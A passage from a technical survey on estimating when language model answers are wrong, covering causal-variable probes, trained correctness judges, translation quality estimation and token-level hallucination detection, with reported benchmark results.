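Many activation patterns may correlate with right answers in the training data without helping to produce them, and those patterns may disappear when the questions change. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares three families of features: output probabilities, ordinary activations, and activations tied to a *causal variable*. A causal variable is an intermediate result that the model needs to reach its answer.

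One of their tasks, PriceTag, asks whether an item's price lies within a range. For a range of $5 to $10, the model has to work out whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. To find where the model stores one of these results, researchers run it on two questions, for example with prices of $7 and $12. They copy part of the activation from the second run into the first:

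h_new = h_first + RRᵀ(h_second − h_first)

R selects a few directions in the activation, and the swap changes only those. If the copied part holds the result for the upper limit, the answer to the first question should change from yes to no. A search procedure adjusts R so that swaps have the predicted effect as often as possible.

Huang and colleagues used the located variable to compute a confidence score in two ways. *Counterfactual simulation* copies the variable from a new question into several questions that the model has already answered correctly, and measures how reliably the outputs change as predicted. *Value probing* trains a classifier to read the variable's value and uses the probability of the most likely value as the score, which avoids the extra model runs that counterfactual simulation needs.

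The experiments tested these methods on five tasks, mainly with Llama 3 8B. On familiar data, causal features had no consistent advantage. On IOI, in which the model completes a sentence with the correct one of two names, counterfactual simulation was nearly perfect, with an AUROC of 0.999 against 0.822 for an ordinary probe. But the ordinary probe did better on PriceTag, MMLU and UnlearnHP.

The advantage appeared when details that shouldn't affect the answer were changed. The table gives AUROC for one change per task. The ordinary probe reads the last token of the prompt.

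| Task and change | Ordinary probe, before the change | Ordinary probe, after | Best output-probability score, after | Counterfactual simulation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag: new currency format | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| IOI: names in another language | 0.822 | 0.607 | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL (facts): different examples in the prompt | 0.895 | 0.858 | 0.739 | 0.931 |
| MMLU (exam questions): distracting text | 0.804 | 0.694 | 0.770 | 0.810 |
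| UnlearnHP (following instructions): reworded template | 0.940 | 0.648 | 0.739 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was best in 8 of the 10 changes Huang and colleagues tried and raised the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Some of the benefit comes from location alone. When they moved the ordinary probe to the location that held the causal variable, its AUROC under these changes rose from 0.607 to 0.806 on IOI and from 0.627 to 0.693 on PriceTag. Its AUROC stayed nearly the same on MMLU and UnlearnHP, probably because the last prompt token was already the right location.

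The method requires a description of how the model solves the task, and nobody has one for most questions users ask. Even for MMLU, whose subjects have little in common except the multiple-choice format, the description was very incomplete. The changes also left the underlying task the same, so they tested robustness to presentation, not transfer to new tasks.

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested both methods on code. Two models wrote programs and then gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether each program was correct. The researchers trained predictors of whether that verdict was right, and tested each predictor on programs in its training language (Python, C++ or Java) and in the other two. The table gives average AUROC.

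| Confidence score | Qwen3-Coder: same language | Qwen3-Coder: other language | gpt-oss-20b: same language | gpt-oss-20b: other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the causal features kept most of their accuracy in a new language. Value probes on randomly chosen directions reached only 0.48 to 0.61, so the benefit didn't come merely from using fewer inputs. For gpt-oss-20b, neither causal method was significantly better than the best alternative.

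Changing the benchmark lowered scores more. When Campos and colleagues trained predictors on programming puzzles and tested them on practical tasks that use software libraries, every trained predictor for Qwen3-Coder scored between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing.

They also found that the directions that control a verdict may carry no information about whether it is right. In some layers of gpt-oss-20b, swapping the part they had located changed the verdict as predicted more than 90% of the time, but value probing there predicted whether the verdict was right no better than it did with random directions.

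### Transfer to other questions and tasks

Ordinary probes often transfer well between sets of factual questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained such probes on TriviaQA, using only activations from the question, and tested them on five other datasets. For comparison, they trained a predictor on a general-purpose embedding of the question's text, which contains nothing about the base model's internal state. The table gives the range of AUROC across six models.

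| Test questions | Probe | Question text only |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The text-only predictor did better than the probe on TriviaQA for five of the six models, but its accuracy fell much more on other datasets. The probe therefore seems to use something about the base model that the wording of the question doesn't reveal. The probe transferred to simple sums such as 5 plus 2 but failed on GSM8K. The obstacle may be GSM8K's multi-step reasoning, which the model hasn't begun when the probe reads its activations, rather than arithmetic itself.

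Other studies also report success with factual questions. Bhatnagar and colleagues used four datasets, including the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro, training on one at a time and testing on the others. Most AUROCs were between 72 and 88 when the predictor used only the question, and between 75 and 93 when it also used the answer. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU itself.

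Broader tests are less encouraging. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on seven datasets and found good transfer among TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, all of which test general knowledge. Probes for biology and math questions did not transfer well to other datasets. The probes' weights help explain this. Their *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions but below 0.5 for most pairs.

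Some probes that seem to transfer to new datasets predict errors no better than a method that needs no training. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most pairs gave an AUROC above 0.5, partly because a reversed ranking counted as a success, so 0.4 became 0.6. They then subtracted the AUROC of a method without training, which uses the lowest output score among the exact answer tokens. The probes kept little advantage except between tasks that require similar skills.

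How well a probe transfers to new data also depends on the base model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) moved probes between three factual datasets without refitting the probes. Those for Llama 3.2 3B kept about 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common outcome, but the advantage collapsed for Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 2 2B.

Training a probe on several datasets does not ensure that it will work on a new one. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), neither a standard probe nor an improved one worked reliably on a third question-answering dataset after training on two others. Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six datasets and still saw a large drop in performance on a seventh. A probe trained on all seven did almost as well as probes trained separately for each task.

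Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found a similar pattern in the related problem of telling a model's true statements from its false ones. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes transferred well among five kinds of truth, including definitions, logic and facts about fictional worlds. The probes scored only about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to agree with a user, or when the prompt told it to play a dishonest person. Probes trained on all the kinds together performed well on each.

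Ying and colleagues argue that a model's activations contain some directions that separate true from false in many domains and others that do so in only one, and that a probe trained on one domain learns a mixture of both. They could predict almost perfectly (R² = 0.98) how well a probe would transfer to a new domain by measuring its similarity to a second probe trained on that domain. Their measure was a version of cosine similarity that ignores directions in which the test activations barely vary. Developers can't use this method until they have labelled examples from the new domain, because they need them to train the second probe. The safest course is to train the original probe on labelled answers to every kind of question the product will receive.

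### Whether the model "knows" that it is wrong

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that correlates with whether the answer is right. It doesn't show that the model represents its answer as wrong, because the probe learned from labels from outside the model. For instance, if a model often makes mistakes about obscure people, a probe could predict those mistakes by detecting that a name is obscure.

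One way to test a probe is to compare it with a predictor that uses only the question. Kazei used four such predictors, some of which also used the question's subject and expected difficulty. For Qwen3 1.7B on his own benchmark, activations improved prediction accuracy by at most about three percentage points, which could be noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, they improved it by 21 to 25 points on two public datasets.

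A probe's value for selective answering depends on how much it adds to the other information a system has. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, added a probe to an error predictor that already used the text of the prompt and answer, token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe raised AUROC by 0.039 on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, but by only 0.004 on a task that asked for the catalog number of a security weakness or attack technique. By itself, the probe did better on the catalog-number task, but the catalog number alone already predicted most of the errors there.

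Probes can also be tested on whether they separate right from wrong answers to the *same* question, where detecting a hard question doesn't help. Campos and colleagues ran this test on predictors of whether a program was correct. When the programming language changed, the predictors had AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.81 over all programs but only 0.58 to 0.64 among programs for the same problem, so much of their apparent performance came from detecting hard problems.

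Orgad and colleagues got a more favorable result by having a probe choose among 30 of the model's answers to each question. This raised accuracy on all three tasks they tried, by 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of questions. The gains were largest where the model showed no preference for the right answer across its attempts. In those cases, the activations held usable information about which answer was right that the model's choice of words didn't reflect.

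Probes may be less accurate on the errors that semantic entropy misses, in which the model repeats the same mistake. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to recognize different patterns of behavior from a single answer. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions on which the model gives many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which it consistently gives the same wrong one. If the model has learned a falsehood as firmly as a fact, its activations may differ little between the two.

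Even when the information is present, the model may not use it. Researchers can test this by shifting the activations along the probe's direction while the model runs. Ying and colleagues found that shifts along directions specific to one domain made the model favor correct answers more, while shifts along a general truth direction slightly worsened its performance.

Kazei did the same with a direction that separates refusals from wrong answers in Qwen3 1.7B. The direction controlled how replies began but not the knowledge behind them. Pushing the activations one way along it made most of the wrong answers begin like refusals, but only about a third became actual refusals. Making the model start with the same words, without changing its activations, worked equally well. Pushing the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers and left the right answers unchanged.

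## Language models trained to judge whether an answer is correct

A language model acting as a *judge* reads a question and an answer and estimates how likely the answer is to be right. Unlike a language model used as a grader, it isn't given the reference answer, but it can draw on its own knowledge of the subject. The judge can be the base model itself or a different model. Because it needs only text, it can assess a base model behind an API, whereas a probe needs access to the base model's activations.

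### Asking a model without training it

Kadavath and colleagues introduced a score called *P(True)* in 2022. The judge reads an answer and a question about whether it is true, and the score compares the probabilities of the two possible replies:

P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False"))

If "True" has a probability of 0.6 and "False" has 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.75. Some versions use "yes" and "no" instead.

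*P(IK)*, where IK stands for "I know", is a model's estimate, before it answers, of the probability that it will get the question right. Like a probe that reads only the question, it gives the same score to every answer the model might write. *Stated confidence* is a number the model writes out, such as "my confidence is 0.75" in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025). Stated confidence works with any API because it doesn't require token probabilities.

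Without training, these scores were poor in older models. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested P(True) with OPT-30B on three question-answering datasets and found an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.54, about the same as guessing. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, found that as open models became more accurate, their calibration didn't improve and they got only slightly better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. They suggest that models may pick up poor calibration from human writing, since people often misjudge how much they know about unfamiliar subjects. Newer models can do better, as GPT-4.1 did in Mbacke and colleagues' tests.

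### Training on graded answers

Training a judge starts like training a probe, with labelled answers from the base model. Three steps follow:

1. Developers put each question and answer into a prompt that asks whether the answer is correct, and add "yes" or "no" according to the label.
2. They train the judge to give the right word a high probability. They usually adjust only a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA.
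3. For a new answer, the probability of "yes" is the confidence score.

The loss for each example is −log p, where p is the probability of the right word. This encourages calibration. Suppose the judge can't tell the answers in some group apart, and 70% of them are right. If it gives them all the score p, its average loss is

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p is 0.7.

Kapoor and colleagues trained judges on up to 20,000 graded answers. Training on about 1,000 was enough to beat the untrained methods and worked almost as well as training on the full set. Fine-tuning with LoRA worked better than training a small network on the model's unchanged activations, especially when the base model wrote its own answers instead of choosing from a list.

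In mathematics, researchers often call such judges *reward models* or *verifiers*. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, had a 70-billion-parameter model write 96 solutions to each of 1,319 school-level problems. A reward model scored the solutions, and the system chose the final answer with the highest total score. Withholding the 30% of answers whose best solutions scored lowest cut the error rate among the answers given from 14.1% to 2.7%. This withheld about 161 of the 186 wrong answers, but also about 235 right ones. Withholding half cut the error rate to 1.5%.

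Chen and colleagues' method, ASPIRE, trains a model to judge its own answers. The model first learns to answer the questions in a dataset. It then writes ten likely answers to each training question and learns to mark them "correct" or "wrong". The final score combines this judgment with the answer's probability:

score = 0.75 × average log-probability of the answer's tokens + 0.25 × log p("correct")

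With OPT-2.7B on CoQA, this combined score had an AUROC of 0.803, compared with 0.746 for semantic entropy. On TriviaQA, combining the learned judgment with the answer's probability gave an AUROC of 0.844, compared with 0.764 for the judgment alone and 0.817 for the probability alone.

### One judge for eight base models

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, asked whether one judge could learn from the past answers of many base models. They collected responses to the MMLU exam questions from eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, which explained their answers in 198 tokens on average. They then trained Qwen3-8B on about 10,000 labelled responses from each model, naming the model in every prompt. For comparison, they trained eight single-model judges from Qwen3-8B, each on the responses of only one base model.

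The table shows results for two of the base models on about 3,500 new questions.

| Confidence score | Llama3.1-8B: AUROC | Llama3.1-8B: calibration error | Gemma3-27B: AUROC | Gemma3-27B: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), untrained | 0.807 | 0.219 | 0.707 | 0.197 |
| Stated confidence, untrained | 0.805 | 0.160 | 0.738 | 0.160 |
| Single-model judge | 0.857 | 0.017 | 0.811 | 0.037 |
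| Eight-model judge | 0.890 | 0.023 | 0.865 | 0.029 |

Training greatly reduced the calibration error, and learning from eight models improved the ranking further. The eight-model judge had a higher AUROC than the single-model judge for every base model, averaging 0.866 against 0.825. Xiao and colleagues found similar gains on TriviaQA and on a task of writing database queries.

In selective answering with Llama3-70B as the base model, coverage at a risk of 5% was 30.0 percentage points higher with the eight-model judge than with Llama3-70B's own P(True), and 10.8 points higher than with the single-model judge. The 30-point gain partly reflects a weak baseline, since P(True) had an AUROC of only 0.584 for this model.

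The eight-model judge also had eight times as much training data as each single-model judge. When Xiao and colleagues trained both kinds until they stopped improving, the eight-model judge reached an AUROC of 0.912 on Llama3.1-8B and the single-model judge reached 0.894. The gap shrank from 0.033 to 0.018, and the single-model judge slightly passed the eight-model judge's original score. Developers who have only one model's past answers can therefore get much of the benefit by training longer.

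Calibration also depended on the training settings. A single-model judge that updated its weights after every 16 examples had a calibration error of 0.025. One that updated after every example had an error of 0.146, even though it classified slightly more answers correctly.

Developers who can't train a judge can instead give a model examples of past answers in its prompt. Xiao and colleagues showed Qwen3-32B the five most similar past questions, with the base model's responses and their labels, then prompted it to state its confidence in the new answer. When Gemma3-27B was the base model, the examples raised the AUROC from 0.725 to 0.796. But the calibration error was still 0.119, and each judgment took about 2.6 seconds, compared with 0.125 seconds for the trained judge. The examples did not help the smaller Qwen3-8B.

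### What the judge learns from

Xiao and colleagues trained judges that were given only part of each example, to find out which information matters. The table shows the judges' AUROC on Llama3.1-8B's answers.

| What the judge sees | Single-model judge | Eight-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and answer letter | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

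A judge that sees only the question can learn which kinds of question the base model tends to get wrong. If it also sees the answer letter, it can compare the answer with what it learned about the subject in training. Judges improve further when they see the full response, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to its wording, such as "I believe the answer is 4" instead of "4". But a full response often contains reasoning too, so the judge may also be finding mistakes in that reasoning.

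The base model's name contributed little. Removing it lowered the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847 for the eight-model judge that was given answer letters. Most of what this judge learned therefore applied to language models in general.

Kapoor and colleagues also tested how much a judge depends on the question alone. They kept the correctness labels in the training data but replaced all the answers with wrong ones, so only the question could help predict the label. This judge did about as well as a probe, but clearly worse than a judge trained on the real answers. A judge's skill therefore comes partly from recognizing hard topics and partly from assessing the answer itself.

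### New base models and new questions

The eight-model judge worked well on models whose answers it hadn't been trained on. For Phi-3-mini, its AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a judge trained on Phi-3-mini's answers. For Qwen3-32B, the two kinds of judge were almost equal, at 0.877 and 0.876.

New questions caused more problems, mainly with calibration. When Xiao and colleagues tested the judge trained on MMLU on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.896, almost the same as the 0.895 of a single-model judge trained on TriviaQA. But its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the judge trained on TriviaQA. They then used 5% of the TriviaQA data to fit a smooth curve that converts each raw score into the observed share of right answers. This reduced the calibration error to 0.031 and left the ranking unchanged.

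This transfer is fairly easy because both datasets mostly test knowledge, and probes often transfer well between such datasets too. But a judge can still become much less useful on new factual questions, as Terven and colleagues' judge did when they moved it from TriviaQA to NQ-Open.

Such failures may occur partly because a judge uses different information on unfamiliar questions. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to estimate P(IK) on multiple-choice questions. They measured a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the correct option. On new topics, the trained estimates had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy, compared with 0.04 for untrained stated confidence.

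The estimates followed accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on more distant ones they followed *consistency*, which is high when the model puts most of its probability on one option, whether or not that option is right. For example, Qwen3.5-9B's estimates on new medical topics had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The estimates never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although the model did worse than that on many questions because it strongly preferred a wrong option. A judge that relies on consistency misses mistakes the model makes repeatedly, as semantic entropy does.

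### Whether a model is the best judge of itself

A base model might have information about its own errors that no other model has, which researchers call *privileged access*. To test this, Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to judge their own MMLU answers and each other's. The table gives AUROC.

| Base model | What the judge sees | Qwen as judge | Llama as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
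| Qwen | Question only | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Llama | Question only | 0.753 | 0.747 |
| Qwen | Full response | 0.838 | 0.784 |
| Llama | Full response | 0.875 | 0.788 |

Qwen was the better judge in every row, even of Llama's answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama 78.3%. In a test of five smaller models without training as judges, Qwen3-8B was also the best judge of all five, but it judged its own answers least well. It may have accepted some of its own mistakes because it would make them again. Kapoor and colleagues had already found that Mistral 7B judged LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than LLaMA-2 7B did.

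The question-only results are consistent with models having a small advantage at predicting their own errors. Qwen's lead was 0.031 when it predicted its own errors and 0.006 when it predicted Llama's. In all three question-only pairings with published AUROCs, the better judge had a larger lead on its own errors, by 0.010 to 0.025. Differences this small could be due to chance.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found stronger evidence of a small self-advantage. They used probes to predict each base model's errors from the question alone, based on either that model's own activations or another model's. Over whole test sets, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of math questions, so a sign that one model will fail often predicts the other's failure too.

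Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, the base model's own activations predicted correctness better for factual questions but not for math. On TriviaQA, their AUROC was 0.015 to 0.034 higher than that of the best alternative across the four models tested. This is possibly because models remember different facts, while the difficulty of a math problem depends mostly on the problem rather than on the model.

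This test probably exaggerates the advantage. On these questions, one model is always right when the other is wrong, so any sign in the other model's activations that it will succeed leads to the wrong prediction about the first. A deployed system also can't select these questions in advance, because that requires knowing which answers are right.

Other studies suggest that models tend to find the same things hard, which leaves little for a model to know about itself in particular. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, had 12 models, including frontier models, predict how often they would succeed in different subjects. The predictions a model made after seeing the exact questions had an average correlation of 0.43 with its results. The other models' predictions about themselves, averaged together, had a correlation of 0.62 with those results, and their actual success rates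 had a correlation of 0.83. Only about 4% of the reliable variation between subjects was specific to one model. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) reports that training a model on its own past accuracy taught it roughly how accurate it was overall, but that training it on another model's past accuracy worked about as well for predicting which kinds of task it would find hard.

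There is more evidence of privileged access when models predict what they will do than when they predict whether they will be right. Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behavior did so better than other models trained on the same data. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behavior helped predict that behavior more than explanations from other models did, even stronger ones. However, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) made a similar comparison between Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and found no advantage for the model predicting itself.

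Researchers also disagree about what Binder and colleagues' result means. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that a model could succeed by internally working out its response and then describing it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses another possibility, that models are best at predicting models similar to themselves, and every model is most similar to itself.

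Neither ability would show whether an answer is right. A model could correctly predict that it will answer "Gerald Ford" to the question about the pardon without any indication that the right answer is Nixon. For selective answering, the judge's knowledge and its training on past answers matter more than whether it is the base model.

### When the base model is stronger than its judge

A judge that sees only a final answer may solve the question again and check whether the two answers match. Suppose the base model is right on 80 of 100 questions. The judge would answer 70 correctly, including 65 that the base model also gets right. On 6 other questions, both models give the same wrong answer. The judge then accepts 71 answers, 65 right and 6 wrong, so the risk falls from 20% to about 8%, but it also rejects 15 right answers. A judge weaker than the base model can therefore be useful if the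 two make different mistakes. If the judge is more accurate than the base model, the system may do better to use the judge's own answers, unless they cost too much to generate.

A judge that can read the base model's reasoning may not need to solve the question itself. Uesato and colleagues trained one reward model only on whether each solution's final answer was right, but its scores agreed more often with human labels of the individual steps (85%) than with the labels it was trained on (77%). They suspect that recognizing correct steps was easier for the reward model to learn than working out the answer internally. They warn that this may not apply outside math, because flawed reasoning more often leads to a right answer there.

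Xiao and colleagues tested judges of different strengths by having three sizes of Gemma3 judge one another's answers on MMLU. The table shows the share of answers each trained judge correctly classified as right or wrong.

| Base model | 4B judge | 12B judge | 27B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 68.7% | 81.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma3-12B | 77.2% | 79.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemma3-27B | 79.4% | 81.2% | 82.5% |

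Larger judges did better for every base model. The 4B judge was of little use for classifying the 27B model's answers. It classified 79.4% of them correctly, but calling every answer right would have achieved 78.8%, because the 27B model gets that share of the questions right.

Training on several models' past answers partly makes up for a judge's limited knowledge. An 8-billion-parameter judge trained on eight models' answers had an AUROC of 0.894 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.878 for the 7B version, 0.844 for the 32B and 0.840 for the 72B. The AUROC of judges trained on a single model's answers fell more, from 0.864 for the 3B version to 0.776 for the 72B.

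Xiao and colleagues argue that a judge with almost no knowledge of the right answer can still use what it has learned about which questions are hard. The eight-model judge's AUROC of 0.781 when it saw only the question supports this. But MMLU is a weak test of this claim, because an 8-billion-parameter model can answer many of its questions. A judge might do much worse on tasks where it can neither find the answer nor follow the base model's reasoning.

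## Predicting which part of a long answer is wrong

Most of the error predictors described so far give one score to a whole answer, which is enough when the answer is a name or a date. But a biography might make 30 claims, two of them false. With only one score, a system has to either show the whole biography, including the false claims, or withhold it and lose the 28 true ones. For long answers, the error predictor has to score individual words, phrases or claims.

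### Quality estimation for translations

Researchers in machine translation worked on this problem first. *Quality estimation* means judging a translation against its source text, without a human reference translation. This is easier than judging an answer to an open question, because the source text determines what the translation should say.

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that translates the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian") as "I don't speak Spanish!" A sentence-level predictor gives this translation a low score, such as 25%. A word-level or span-level predictor should flag only "I" and "Spanish."

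The labels used to be simple tags, OK or BAD, on each word. In 2023, WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, introduced a competition for finding *error spans*, according to a short history in *TTLab at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026). A span is a stretch of text that an annotator marks as wrong. Two labelling schemes are common:

- In MQM, annotators give each span a category and a severity. The translation usually loses one point for a minor error and five for a major one, so one major and two minor errors give −7.
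- In ESA, annotators mark spans and severities without categories, then rate the translation from 0 to 100 themselves.

Early predictors, such as those of Blatz and colleagues (2004) and Specia and colleagues (2009), used hand-designed features. Later ones are neural networks that take the text itself as input. COMETKiwi (2022) is trained on human ratings to score a translation against its source, and a related model, xCOMET, also marks error spans.

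These networks normally return a single number, even for text unlike anything in their training data. Glushkova, Zerva and colleagues added a confidence interval in *Uncertainty-Aware Machine Translation Evaluation* (2021). They either ran one network several times, with different random parts switched off each time, or trained several networks separately. They treated the scores as a sample from a bell curve. For example, if five runs give 62, 70, 58, 75 and 65, the mean is 66 and the standard deviation is 6.7, so a 90% interval runs from about 55 to 77. A wide interval is a sign that the score is unreliable.

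Switching off parts of the network requires repeated runs and makes the score itself less accurate. *Early-Exit and Instant Confidence Translation Quality Estimation* (2025) avoids both problems by training the network to predict the score and its own error in a single run. Where the network predicted the largest errors, its scores were off by more than 20 points.

### How well predictors locate translation errors

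The 2025 WMT competition measured span detection with character-level F1, which combines *precision*, the share of flagged characters that are really in an error, and *recall*, the share of the error characters that the predictor flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an annotator marks "I" and "Spanish", eight characters in all, and the predictor flags "speak Spanish", which has 13. Seven characters overlap, so precision is 7/13, recall is 7/8 and F1 is 67%. A predictor that finds the right characters but gets the severity wrong receives half credit.

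The best of the main entries had an average F1 of only 13.5% over 16 language pairs. On the 14 pairs with a second human annotator, it averaged 13.0%, while the second annotator averaged about 40%. (Lavie and colleagues report 47.5% for the annotator, which doesn't match their figures for the individual pairs.) The annotator's score ranged from 12% (English to Japanese and English to Chinese) to 93% (English to Maasai). Translations into Maasai were often so bad that annotators marked the whole text. When each translation counted equally instead of each character, a different entry led, with 30.3% against 13.5%.

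Low scores like these can come from poor predictors or from incomplete labels. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, found evidence that the labels are incomplete. They had three professional linguists mark errors in each of 600 English-to-Russian translations from the 2024 and 2025 competitions. The competitions' annotations contained only 12% of the errors that an expert marked, and even another expert found only 47%.

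Popov and colleagues then had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each list the errors in a translation, and used Claude to merge the lists. The merged lists had an F1 of 52.1% against an expert's annotations, compared with 45.5% for another expert. GPT-5.4 alone reached 48.7%. The merged system cost about $1,720 per 10,000 translations, while one pass by an expert cost about $48,920. These F1 values aren't comparable with the competition's, because Popov and colleagues matched whole spans instead of counting characters.

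The merged system scored much worse against the 2025 competition's labels for other languages. In English-to-Italian translation, it found 70% of the marked errors, but only 10.5% of its flags matched a marked error. Popov and colleagues attribute the low precision to how few errors those annotators marked. That is plausible given the Russian results, but experts did not check the extra flags in Italian.

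General-purpose language models now predict overall translation scores far better than the older trained networks do. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026) reports results from the 2026 competition, which correlated differences in predicted scores between translations with differences in human scores. The top-ranked entry, Gemini 3.6 Flash, which was given no reference translation, had a correlation of 0.736, compared with 0.426 for COMETKiwi, one of the older networks.

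The same competition added a task close to selective answering, in which systems decide whether a translation is free of errors and ready to publish without human editing (WMT26, 2026). A translation counted as error-free if annotators rated it at least 85 and marked no spans. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, had GPT-5.4 give an overall score without naming any errors, then applied a threshold. They preferred prompts whose results changed little when the threshold moved slightly, because the best threshold on old data might not suit the new labels. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) instead describes a system that lists errors first and calls a translation error-free if the list is empty.

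### Finding invented names and facts as a model writes

An answer to an open question has no source text to check against, so the labels must come from elsewhere. Systems such as FActScore and SAFE use a language model to split an answer into *atomic claims*, each stating one fact, then search for evidence and judge each claim. This is slow because one sentence can produce dozens of claims, and each may need several searches. The rewritten claims also don't match the answer word for word, which makes them awkward labels for a predictor that works word by word.

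In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) labelled entities, such as names, dates and citations, at their positions in the text. Base models wrote long answers to questions about topics including science, famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity and marked it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted the last two as invented.

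Probes trained on these labels read the base model's activations at each token and estimate the chance that the token belongs to an invented entity. Often only part of an entity is wrong, as in "born in 2002", where the error may be only in the last digits. The training objective therefore came to require a high score on only one token of an invented entity, but low scores on every token of a supported one. In testing, an entity's score was the highest score among its tokens.

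The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. The untrained scores were perplexity, token entropy and a version of semantic entropy. Training the LoRA probe also fine-tunes the base model. HealthBench (medical questions) and MATH were not in the training data.

| Test set | Best untrained score, AUROC | Simple probe, AUROC | LoRA probe, AUROC | Errors the LoRA probe caught at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
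| LongFact (long answers) | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 | 72% |
| HealthBench (long answers) | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 | 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 | 95% |
| MATH (whole solutions) | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 | 65% |

Every method did worse on long answers than on short ones, and the untrained scores dropped most. Probes trained only on short answers also did about 0.10 worse on long answers than probes trained on long ones, however many short examples they had. Developers who want to check long answers therefore still need expensive labels for long answers, but they may be able to share those labels across models. A probe for Mistral Small did about as well when trained on Llama 3.1 8B's labelled answers as when trained on Mistral Small's own.

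Errors in the labels make these results less certain. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of them. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The same procedure labelled both the training and the test data for long answers, so the probe may score somewhat higher by reproducing the procedure's mistakes, such as marking obscure but real names as invented because a search found nothing.

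The method is also weak at detecting false relations between real entities. For example, "Jimmy Carter pardoned Richard Nixon" is false, but both names are real, so there is no invented entity to flag. The labelling procedure sometimes marked a whole phrase in such cases, but not reliably.

### Removing claims instead of whole answers

With a score for each claim, a system can delete the doubtful claims and show the rest. Coverage becomes the share of claims kept, and risk the share of kept claims that are false. Suppose a model writes six claims about Gerald Ford:

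| Claim | Label | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|
| Ford became president on August 9, 1974. | true | 0.97 |
| He pardoned Richard Nixon a month later. | true | 0.95 |
| He lost the 1976 election to Jimmy Carter. | true | 0.93 |
| His vice president was Nelson Rockefeller. | true | 0.88 |
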